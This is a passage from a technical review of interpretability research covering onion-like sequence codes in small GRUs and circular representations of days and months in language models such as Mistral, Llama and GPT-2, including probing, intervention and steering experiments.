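| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

At 64 channels, the onion edit succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the best linear swap. Extra flexibility is unlikely to explain the gap, because the onion edit has 2,176 adjustable numbers at this size, while a rotation of a 64-dimensional space has 2,016 degrees of freedom even before DAS assigns coordinates to positions.

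As a control, Csordás and colleagues disabled the learned scaling by fixing γ and β at 1, and accuracy fell to 0.21. This is close to the accuracy of an edit with the right scale for only one position, which would succeed about 17% of the time on sequences of four to nine tokens with each position equally likely to be edited. The control still leaves some scaling in place, because the formula becomes s_j = g + b + j, which changes with position. If g + b were −10, for example, the size of the scale would fall steadily from 9 at the first position to 1 at the ninth. The control therefore shows that the learned, mostly exponential scaling matters, but it doesn't measure how well an edit would work without any scaling.

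### The MLP probe fails too

Csordás and colleagues also trained five decoders to recover the sequence from h_L in the networks with 64 channels. The linear probe and the MLP probe, which predicted all the tokens at once, had accuracies of 0.01 and 0.04.

A third decoder, the onion probe, follows the peeling procedure. A small MLP identifies the dominant token, then the probe subtracts that token's learned vector at the scale for its position and passes the remainder back to the MLP. This probe reached 0.97.

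The other two decoders were GRUs that started from h_L and were trained to output the sequence. One received its own previous output at each step, as the original network did, and reached 0.98. The other received no feedback and reached 0.25. It could update its state at every step, but it had no direct signal of which token to remove.

The probe scores of 0.01 and 0.04 should be interpreted with care because they almost certainly measure how often the probe gets a whole sequence right. The paper specifies exact matches for the networks and the edits but labels the probe results only as accuracy. Scores for individual tokens should be higher than these, since random guessing would get 3% of tokens right and even a weak linear probe should be able to read the dominant first token.

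The test sequences were also long, because Csordás and colleagues excluded any sequence that occurred in training. A million random training sequences contain practically every possible sequence of one or two tokens and about 98% of those with three, so nearly all the test sequences must have had four to nine tokens. If errors were independent and equally likely at every position, the linear probe could have decoded about 40% of individual tokens correctly and still scored 0.01, and the MLP could have decoded nearly 60% and scored 0.04. The probes probably recovered only the first token or two. A breakdown of accuracy by position would show whether they did.

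The low scores are informative because linear probes scored much higher by the same measure on other networks, reaching 0.31 at 128 channels, 0.89 at 256 and 0.99 at 1,024. At 256 channels, the probe could read most sequences, but swapping position subspaces mostly failed. A network that stores pairs of tokens would produce both results. A linear probe can read a token from the pairs that contain it, but a swap that changes only one of those pairs makes them inconsistent.

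The MLP's failure matters because researchers usually try an MLP next when a linear probe fails. An MLP probe worked in Othello-GPT because it only had to combine two stored facts. Here, a researcher who tried both probes would probably have concluded that most of the sequence was missing from h_L.

A large enough feedforward network could decode an onion representation by imitating the original network's output procedure, because that procedure, including its feedback, is a fixed computation that starts from h_L. Csordás and colleagues' claim that decoding is impossible without feedback is therefore too strong. Their experiments show that the probes they trained did not learn to imitate this procedure.

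### Why a linear readout can't find the second token

A linear readout provably fails in the idealised toy model. For a sequence of two tokens, h = x₁ + γx₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the vectors of the first and second tokens and γ is between 0 and 1. A linear readout for the second position scores every token, as a linear probe does, and picks the one with the highest score.

Choose any two tokens k and m, and write **k** and **m** for their vectors. Let v be the readout weights for k minus those for m, and let c be the difference between their offsets. The readout prefers k to m when v·h + c is positive. Write p = v·**k** and q = v·**m**. To be right on all four sequences of these tokens, the readout has to satisfy

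| Sequence | Second token | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (m, k) | k | q + γp + c > 0 |
| (k, m) | m | p + γq + c < 0 |
| (k, k) | k | p + γp + c > 0 |
| (m, m) | m | q + γq + c < 0 |

Subtracting the second requirement from the first gives (1 − γ)(q − p) > 0, so q must be greater than p. Subtracting the fourth from the third gives (1 + γ)(p − q) > 0, so p must be greater than q. These can't both be true, so no linear readout works.

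The proof holds for any number of dimensions and any angles between the token vectors, so a larger space would not help as long as both positions use the same directions and differ only by one scale factor.

If k is +1, m is −1, and the second token is scaled by γ = 0.4, the sequences (m, m), (m, k), (k, m) and (k, k) fall on a line at −1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.4. A threshold at 0 identifies the first token, but no single threshold can identify the second because it alternates m, k, m, k along the line.

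For two tokens, an MLP can add the extra thresholds, but longer sequences need many more of them. With nine positions there are 2⁹ = 512 points on the line, and the last token alternates from each point to the next. An MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units, working from this line alone, would need at least 510 of them to follow all 511 changes. Peeling avoids this by repeating one simple step nine times. The need for so many units is probably partly why the MLP probe did so badly on the trained networks, although those networks have more than one direction to work with.

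The proof covers only codes in which every channel shrinks at the same rate. Suppose a network stores the tokens in two groups of channels, with a scale factor of 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other:

h_A = x₁ + 0.8x₂ and h_B = x₁ + 0.4x₂

Linear readouts can now recover both tokens, since 2h_B − h_A = x₁ gives the first and h_A − h_B = 0.4x₂ gives the second.

*Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (Orvieto, De and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for networks whose state update is linear. If each channel decays at its own rate and there are at least as many channels as inputs, a linear map can recover every past input exactly. In practice, this recovery can be very sensitive to error. If the two rates above were 0.40 and 0.41, the difference between the groups would be only 0.01x₂, and recovering x₂ would magnify any error a hundredfold. With real-valued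 decay rates, the sensitivity grows exponentially with the number of channels.

Orvieto and colleagues also trained networks of this kind to store the pixels of an image and found a pattern similar to the one in the GRUs. A linear decoder reconstructed the image well when the hidden state was large, but small hidden states needed a nonlinear decoder. In both cases, the state was a linear function of the encoded inputs.

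The onion edit learns a separate γ for each channel, so the trained GRUs may well have several decay rates. The proof therefore explains why a linear probe fails on a pure onion code, but it doesn't establish that every linear readout must fail on the 64-channel GRU. The evidence for that is the trained probe's score of 0.01.

### Do the experiments identify an onion code?

DAS might have failed on the small networks because it is bad at finding small subspaces. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained control GRUs of the same sizes that received only blank padding tokens during output, so they had no feedback. The results for 64 channels are:

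| Test | Trained with feedback | Trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping position subspaces | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Swapping pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Onion edit | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GRU decoder without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU decoder with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |

DAS found pair subspaces in the control networks, so it can work on a hidden state of this size. The linear probe also did well on those networks, so the original probe probably did not fail simply because it had too many outputs or too little training.

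The control networks repeated nearly every test sequence correctly, so 64 channels are enough to store these sequences without the onion code, in a form that a linear probe can decode. The onion code appeared when the network was small and also had feedback, which peeling requires.

The check is less useful at 48 channels, where the control networks repeated only 88% of sequences correctly and swaps of position and pair subspaces scored just 0.06 and 0.18. Because DAS failed on both kinds of network, its failure on the original one is little evidence about the code. The case for an onion representation at 48 channels depends on the accuracy of the onion edit (0.83 with feedback, 0.24 without) and the linear probe's score (0.01 with feedback, 0.31 without).

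The onion edit alone can't show which code a network uses, because it also reached 0.94 at 1,024 channels, where swapping position subspaces worked perfectly. Csordás and colleagues think this happens because the gates in the large networks also close in order. A scale that differs between channels can roughly approximate that pattern.

The formula allows something close to a linear code as a special case. Suppose s₁ is 1 in the first half of the channels and 0 in the second half, and s₂ is the reverse. The two positions then occupy separate subspaces, and s_j ⊙ E[token] describes an ordinary linear code. The learned scales can't switch off this sharply, but they can approximate it by combining channels with different decay rates. More generally, if the hidden state is a sum of separate contributions from each position, subtracting one contribution and adding another will work whatever their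 directions.

The onion probe is even less specific, since it scored 0.96 on the control networks with 64 channels, where the onion edit reached only 0.41. The evidence for an onion code is the combination of results at 64 channels: the linear swaps and both standard probes failed, the onion edit worked, and nearly all of these results reversed in a network of the same size trained without feedback.

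The onion edit also needs more information than a subspace swap. The researcher must know which token to subtract, whereas a swap overwrites whatever the subspace contains. In the toy example, suppose the sequence is (a, b, c) and the researcher tries to put c in second place but wrongly believes that the old token was a. The edit gives 0.6a + 0.4b + 0.56c, and peeling this produces (a, c, b) instead of (a, c, c). The second token is correct, but b takes third place because it was never subtracted.

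The procedure also isn't an ordinary interchange intervention, because the new value comes from a learned table rather than from the network's activation on another input. Csordás and colleagues show how to define a corresponding interchange intervention. The onion probe first splits the hidden state into one token vector per position and a remainder. The researcher then swaps one of these vectors and adds everything back together at the right scales. When the probe decodes the tokens correctly, this has exactly the same effect as the original edit. It also needs no external label, since the probe can decode the old token from the hidden state. However, the edit then depends on a nonlinear, step-by-step decoder. Whether a sum of scaled vectors should count as nonlinear depends on the definition.

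### Limits and later evidence

An onion code suits tasks where the network reads a stored sequence in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues note that it works for repeating a sequence forwards or backwards but can't serve as a general memory, because the network must remove the outer layers before it can read an inner one. They leave open whether the code would be useful in networks trained on more complex, realistic tasks.

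Numerical precision sets another limit. In the toy example, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a single channel that already holds a value near 1 would lose the ninth token. The trained GRUs still learned onion codes easily in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many redundant channels may make up for each one's imprecision, but they don't know how many tokens such a code can hold.

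Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs. They expect similar codes in LSTMs, a related and more widely used kind of RNN with two state vectors, and think transformers and state-space models could also learn them. State-space models are recurrent networks with a simpler state update, and some recent language models use them in place of attention. Onion codes appeared only in the smallest GRUs, but Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models are also under pressure to compress, because they have to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small activation.

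Small size alone may not be enough to produce an onion code, since the control networks were just as small and didn't learn one. Transformers also have less need for an onion code, because attention lets them read the activations of earlier tokens separately instead of packing the whole sequence into one vector. State-space models are more likely to learn onion codes, because they have to carry the past in a fixed-size state and receive their own output as input when they generate text.

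No direct test in either kind of model seems to have appeared by late 2026. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the onion representation among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, and its only examples of networks with this representation are GRUs.

The closest theoretical work, *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca et al., 2026), trained small recurrent networks on a task without feedback, in which they had to output each input again after a fixed delay. In a network with two dimensions and a linear state update, each input's contribution shrank and rotated at every step, so both its direction and its magnitude depended on the input's age. Without the rotation, this would be an onion code with the newest input at the largest magnitude. Rotation makes sense in this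 task because a fixed linear readout has to pick out one input while newer ones are still present and can't be removed first. The result fits the idea that onion codes depend on feedback, but the paper assumes that features are directions and doesn't test for an onion code.

*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) comes closer to the repeat task, with experiments on very small RNNs and state-space models that copy short sequences. Two to five directions in the hidden state were typically enough to reproduce every output token. The stored information therefore occupies few dimensions, which is consistent with either an onion code or a compact linear one.

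Evidence from language models is more indirect. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that concepts from early in a prompt stay readable in the recurrent state of Mamba, a family of state-space language models. In one example, "Seattle" remained the top-ranked word in one layer's state from the mention of the Space Needle to the end of the prompt. An onion code would also keep its earliest item readable throughout, because that item has the largest scale. Telling the codes apart would require checking whether several items from different points in the prompt are readable at the same time.

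*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) presents evidence that the magnitude of a transformer activation carries information of its own, including how deeply a word is nested in the structure of a sentence. That magnitude is the length of the whole activation, whereas an onion code depends on the relative sizes of several tokens added together in one vector. Many transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer, which would erase information held only in the overall length but leave the tokens' ratio of 1 to 0.4 to 0.16 unchanged.

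## Days and months arranged in circles in language models

The Othello network and the small GRUs each learned one artificial task. Language models trained on ordinary text also contain representations that don't fit along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that several of these models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Moving an activation around one of these circles changed the models' answers to calendar questions.

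A circle, unlike the onion code, is easy to decode with most linear probes. Only a regression that predicts the day as a single number from 0 to 6 fails.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps each input in some set to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. Placing any two one-dimensional features side by side makes a two-dimensional one, so they need a way to exclude such combinations. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts, a and b, in either of two ways.

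Engels and colleagues call a feature separable if its two parts, a and b, are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of place names. Their conference poster defines a mixture as the sum of two features that never occur together. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog is a mixture, because a word names only one breed at a time.

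An irreducible multidimensional feature can't be rotated so that its coordinates are independent or so that only one is nonzero at a time. The unit circle is a simple example. Its coordinates are dependent, because x = 1 forces y to be 0, while x = 0 forces y to be 1 or −1. Both coordinates are also nonzero almost everywhere on the circle.

Real activations are noisy, so the researchers replaced these yes/no tests with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around some line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

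The days-of-the-week cluster in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 48%. A perfect seven-sided figure with equally common days would score about 2 bits and 29%, the latter because a line can pass through two of its seven corners. The real cluster is therefore far from this ideal, although it looks less reducible than most of the others the researchers found.

Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of many such features:

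h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each feature f is a point in a low-dimensional space, and its matrix V maps that point into a subspace nearly at right angles to those of the other features. Only a few features are active on any one input. The only change from the linear representation hypothesis is that a feature's subspace can have more than one dimension. Features still add together, and each still occupies a linear subspace.

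### Finding the circles without labels

Engels and colleagues searched for these features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a single direction, so one entry alone can't represent a circle, which spans two dimensions.

Grouping dictionary entries by similarity should collect all the directions that belong to one circle because of how an autoencoder responds to the penalty on using many directions at once. With only two directions, it has to use both for nearly every point on a circle. If it has more, it does better by spreading them around the circle and using only those nearest to each point, which makes neighbouring directions similar to one another. In a toy experiment with one circle and ten directions, the learned directions did spread out this way.

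For each group, the researchers rebuilt the model's activations using only the directions in that group, which removed most of the unrelated information. They then plotted these rebuilt activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. Three contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they sorted 65,536 directions from layer 8 into about 2,700 clusters, inspected around 2,000 and again found circles for days and months. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

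The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component varied with how strongly the feature was active, as did the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

The two scores also picked out these clusters. When Engels and colleagues combined the scores into one ranking of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the scores in another reasonable way moved months down to 105th. The researchers found no other cluster in Mistral that was both easy to interpret and clearly irreducible. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them, for example because most have more than two dimensions.

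### Two calendar tasks

The clusters show that the circles exist, but not that the models use them. To test this, Engels and colleagues used two tasks whose answers depend on the day or month. In the Weekdays task, a model completes sentences such as "Two days from Monday is", with every combination of seven days and delays of one to seven days. The Months task does the same with twelve months and delays of one to twelve months. They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day or month higher than all the others.

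| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |
| Random guessing | 7 of 49 (14%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |

GPT-2 has clear circles but did no better than chance, so having a circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic. The other two models did far better, and 30 of Mistral's 37 errors on the two tasks named the day or month just before the right one. That might be because neighbouring days have similar codes, but a model that miscounted by one would make the same errors. Mistral also got all seven of the "seven days from" questions wrong, although the answer to each is the day in the question.

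### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues edited the activation at the token for the day or month in the question. The steps below are for days, and the steps for months differ only in the number of points on the circle.

They first collected this activation from all 49 prompts and found its top five principal components. Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and reducing them helps avoid overfitting. The matrix W has the five components as its rows, so Wh reduces the activation h to five numbers.

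They then trained a circular probe, which is a linear map from activations to the sine and cosine of an angle. With the days numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the target for day α is

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

The probe P is the 2×5 matrix that brings PWh as close as possible to these targets, measured by squared error.

To change the day to α′, they replaced the activation with

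h′ = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWh̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a point in the plane back into five numbers. (The printed formula subtracts h̄ itself, but the dimensions match only if h̄ there stands for its projection, PWh̄.) The result is exactly at the new day's point on the circle and is average in every other respect. Engels and colleagues left the original activation out of the formula because the model might keep further traces of the old day outside the circle, which could interfere with the edit.

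Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the edit changes Monday to Friday. Friday is day 4, so its point on the circle is (−0.90, −0.43). If the model uses the circle, its answer should move from Wednesday towards Sunday. As in the onion edit, the new value comes from the hypothesis, not from another input.

The researchers tried every change of day or month on every prompt, which gave 294 tests for Weekdays and 1,584 for Months. They measured success using logits, the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The measure was the logit of the old correct answer minus that of the new one, so a more negative number means a more successful edit.

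They compared the circle edit with three others:

| Edit | Inside the top five components | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | New day's point on the circle, otherwise average | Average |
| Top five components | Copied from a prompt with the new day | Unchanged |
| Whole activation | Copied from a prompt with the new day | Copied from the same prompt |
| Average | Average | Average |

In the early layers of both models, and on both tasks, the circle edit had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation, and usually a larger effect than copying the top five components. The edit stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token and no longer use it at its original position.

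The two-dimensional circle edit does better than the five-dimensional edit, even though the latter contains the same plane, probably because copying five components leaves the rest of the old activation in place, including any other traces of the old day, while the circle edit averages them out. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether two dimensions are better than five. A fairer test would average out the rest in both cases. Averaging alone can't explain the circle edit's success, though, because it removes the old day without favouring any particular new one.

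The edit works almost as well as copying the whole activation, which is better evidence for a circle than the fact that it works at all. Suppose a model instead stored the seven days along seven directions at right angles. A circular probe with access to all seven would still fit perfectly, because a linear map can send them to seven points on a circle. The edit would then write a blend of all seven days, with the most weight on the new one. A linear readout would favour the new day, but on average by only a third as much as after copying the whole activation. Editing one plane can have nearly the full effect only if most of the information the model uses about the day lies in that plane.

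### Points off the circle

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points that don't correspond to any real day. In layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each radius from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. They concluded that the angle encodes the day.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that the model uses both dimensions. If only one direction in the plane mattered, the regions for different answers would form parallel stripes, whereas regions that depend on the angle look more like slices of a pie.

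A linear readout is enough for such slices, however. Suppose a later layer scores each day by how far the activation extends in that day's direction, which is a linear function of the activation. Doubling the radius doubles all seven scores, so the same day still scores highest and the answer depends only on the angle.

### Is the circle really there?

A circular probe can partly fit days that aren't arranged in a circle, because it has five adjustable weights for each coordinate and only seven days to match. If the averages for the seven days were scattered at random in the five dimensions, the best fit would still explain 5/7 of the variation in the targets on average, or about 71%. With twelve months, the figure would be about 42%. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence of a circle, especially for days.

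Better evidence comes from methods that don't use the order of the days. The top two principal components alone showed a circle in many layers of both Mistral and Llama. The clustering also found the autoencoder's plane in ordinary text without any day labels.

Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the edit using the autoencoder's plane in layer 8 of Mistral. They still needed labels to fit the circle within the plane, but not to choose the plane. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the original circular probe. These differences correspond to the new answer being about 7 and 13 times as likely as the old one, respectively. They don't measure how often the new answer ranked first among all seven days.

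The autoencoder's plane also worked better in layer 6. When the researchers applied both layer 8 probes there without refitting them, the original probe had almost no effect (0.029), while the one based on the autoencoder's plane reached −2.32. The original probe probably fitted details specific to layer 8, and the autoencoder seems to have found a plane that the model uses across several layers.

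Another check is to test a probe on a day that an ordinary classifier could not recognise because it was missing from the training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, using a probe that assumes a value's position determines its code through a set of sine waves. The probe learns the waves' frequencies, heights and starting points. In each of six language models, it identified 6 of the 7 held-out days and 11 of the 12 held-out months.

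The only failures were Monday and January, the first items in their lists. When the researchers reversed the lists, the failures moved to Sunday and December, so the problem seems to be how the probe handles zero. These results show that the days and months follow a regular pattern in order, but not that the pattern closes into a circle, because the probe can learn waves that don't repeat after seven days or twelve months.

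In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained circular probes on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recovered a circle across the layers at the token for the day or month in the question. At the final token, where the model works out the answer, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The answer had already begun to form by layer 18, because the model adds ordinary numbers instead of moving around the circle.

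Engels and colleagues had also found a circle for the answer at the final token in Mistral, although the top components there showed no obvious pattern. They used linear regression to subtract everything that the starting day and the delay could explain separately, and what remained in layer 25 formed a clear circle. The day and delay together accounted for 81.9% of the variation in the activations, and adding the sine and cosine of the answer's angle raised this to 91.2%. The edits described above changed only the day in the question, so they don't test whether the model uses this second circle.

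### The linear probe that fails

Suppose the seven days lie exactly on a circle, evenly spaced, and a linear regression tries to predict the day's number from its two coordinates. *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026) describes this kind of model as linear-circular regression and writes the prediction in two equivalent ways:

ŷ = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ = β₀ + A cos(θ − θ₀)

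The second form shows that the regression always predicts a single smooth wave. Such a wave can't follow the sudden drop from 6 back to 0, so the regression fails here, as it did for the hours of a clock.

For seven days, the best fit is ŷ = 3 − cos θ − 2.08 sin θ, which gives these predictions:

| Day | True number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 |
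| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 |

The largest errors are on Sunday and Monday, on either side of the drop. Rounding the predictions gives the right number for only three of the seven days.

The share of variance explained follows from the height of the wave. For N evenly spaced points, the best-fitting wave has amplitude A = 1/sin(π/N) and variance A²/2, while the numbers from 0 to N − 1 have variance (N² − 1)/12. Dividing the first variance by the second gives

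R² = 6 / ((N² − 1) sin²(π/N))

The best linear probe explains 66% of the variance in position for seven days and 63% for twelve months, the same as for the clock. The share falls towards 6/π², or about 61%, as the number of points on the circle grows. More data can't improve it, because the points are already free of noise.

A seven-way linear classifier has no such difficulty. Let its score for day k be

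s_k = x cos(2πk/7) + y sin(2πk/7)

where x and y are the activation's coordinates in the plane. This score is the cosine of the angle between the activation and day k. It equals 1 for the correct day, 0.62 for each of its neighbours and less for the others, so the highest score always identifies the right day. The same classifier works for months, with a smaller gap between 1 and 0.87. A circular probe also succeeds, since it only has to read off x and y.

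Using only the plane of the circle, a linear probe can answer some yes/no questions about the day but not others. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so the probe can pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

The regression fails on a perfect circle, but it may not fail on a language model's activations, which have thousands of other dimensions. If the average activations for the seven days also differ outside the plane of the circle, a regression on the whole activation may predict the numbers much better. With enough independent differences, it could predict the number exactly from each of the seven averages.

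Engels and colleagues' circular probe is linear, and their main intervention depends on it. They don't report a linear classifier that failed to identify the day. Their results therefore differ from those of the GRU experiments, where a linear probe failed and an intervention succeeded. The results show how a researcher who trained linear probes to predict only a single number could miss a representation that other linear probes easily detect.

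### A change of title

The first version of the paper, in 2024, was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. This started a discussion about whether a circle is nonlinear or simply has more than one dimension. Chris Olah joined it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), distinguishing the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

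Engels and colleagues agreed with the distinction and added "One-Dimensionally" to the title. They explain in a footnote to the published version that the circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. The circles therefore contradict a linear representation hypothesis that allows each concept only one direction, but are compatible with one that also allows linear subspaces.

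## Whether the weekday circle is continuous or seven separate states

If the weekday circle is a continuous variable, points between Monday and Tuesday should have a meaning, such as late on Monday night, and moving an activation steadily around the circle should change the model's behaviour steadily. Alternatively, the model may have seven separate states arranged in calendar order, in which case the curve between them is part of the researcher's plot but not of the model's representation.

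A seven-way linear classifier can read everything the weekday circle encodes if the circle has only seven states. If positions between the days also carry information, the classifier could miss it, and reading it takes a circular probe.

Moving days around the circle doesn't settle whether it is continuous or seven separate states, because most of those edits replaced one real day with another. Engels and colleagues also tried 100 different angles, but they recorded only the top-ranked day, which changes in jumps even if the underlying scores change smoothly.

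The circular shape is also weak evidence of a continuous variable. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces such shapes in word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector. To see why, suppose each day has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its two neighbours and 0 to the rest. The principal patterns in this 7×7 table are a constant and pairs of sine and cosine waves. A wave that completes k cycles per week has strength

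λ_k = 1 + cos(2πk/7)

which is 1.62 for one cycle, 0.78 for two and 0.10 for three. Apart from the constant, the strongest pair is therefore the sine and cosine of one cycle per week, which places the seven days on a circle. The calculation uses only seven words, and nothing in it refers to the times between them.

### "Very early" and "very late"

Engels and colleagues' first plots showed the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with no points between neighbouring corners. Their definition of a multidimensional feature doesn't require continuity, but they thought continuity would strengthen the case that the circle represents time.

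In one experiment, Mistral 7B received the phrases "very early" and "very late" followed by "on Monday", "on Tuesday" and so on, and its layer 30 activations were projected onto the plane in which the plain day names vary most. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

These shifts go in the direction expected from a continuous code for time. But the test only plotted positions. It didn't include phrases unrelated to time for comparison, or an edit to check whether the model used the shifts.

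### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving activations along the circle controls a model better than cutting across it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32.

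To fit the curve, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged those with the same correct answer, giving one centroid for each day. They then joined the seven centroids with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through each one. The data therefore fix the curve at seven points, and the spline interpolates between them.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output was a set of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. Taking the square roots of these probabilities makes the straight-line distance between two outputs a standard measure of how much they differ.

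Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps, either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. The curved path from Monday to Thursday passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, and the model's probabilities shifted through the days in that order. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that weren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the task exceeded that of any single answer.

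To measure how natural the outputs were, they took the distance from each output distribution p to the nearest distribution q on the output curve,

D(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

and added it up over the path. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical, so lower totals mean outputs closer to the output curve. They ran the same comparison on months, letters and people's ages, and separately checked how well distances between activations matched distances along the output curve:

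| Task | Total distance, curve | Total distance, straight line | Correlation with output distances, curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the curve reduced the total distance by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve. For weekdays, the path they found followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42.

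The two steering methods differ in more than the shape of their paths. Steering along the curve changed the prompt's activation only within the 64 principal components, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. This could explain part of the difference in their results.

A low total distance also doesn't show that the points between days mean anything. Seven straight segments joining consecutive days would visit the days in the same order and might do about as well as the smooth curve. The output curve is a spline through seven averages, so between the days, the distance is measured to interpolated points. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, describes seven clusters in a circle and treats the curve as a model of them. Goodfire's case for steering along curves doesn't require the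 circle to be continuous.

Smooth changes in probability don't require a continuous variable either. Suppose Monday's score is higher than Tuesday's by g at Monday's centroid and lower by g at Tuesday's, and changes linearly in between. A fraction t of the way to Tuesday, the probability of Tuesday rather than Monday is

1 / (1 + exp(g(1 − 2t)))

If g is 2, this probability rises from 12% to 88% and is 27% a quarter of the way along. If g is 10, it is still below 1% a quarter of the way along and exceeds 99% by three quarters. The same two states can therefore produce a smooth curve or a near-step, depending on how confident the model is in each.

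### Steps at layer 2

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used the same kind of spline but edited activations much earlier in the network. Their main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated with all seven days. In layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the day token's activation around the curve at constant speed and measured the effect at the end of the sentence.

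The model's behaviour hardly changed while the activation was near a day on the circle, but changed rapidly between days. This step pattern also appeared in later layers' activations and grew sharper with depth, so the conversion of scores into probabilities can't be its only cause.

Gupta and colleagues then measured how sensitive the model was at each point on the curve and in the surrounding plane. They used the Jacobian, a table that lists how much each number in the layer 28 activation, y, changes when each number in the layer 2 activation, x, changes slightly. The size of the whole table is its Frobenius norm:

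‖J‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ (∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ)²)

The norm measures how strongly a tiny change in the earlier activation affects the later one, averaged over all directions of change. It had seven minima around the circle, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended radially inwards and outwards from the days.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that language models have regions of activation space where small changes barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where small changes affect it strongly. On this view, each day lies in its own stable region, and the arcs between days cross the boundaries.

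The strength of the pattern depends on the direction of the nudge. These figures show how many times more sensitive each model was between days than at them:

| Direction of nudge | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
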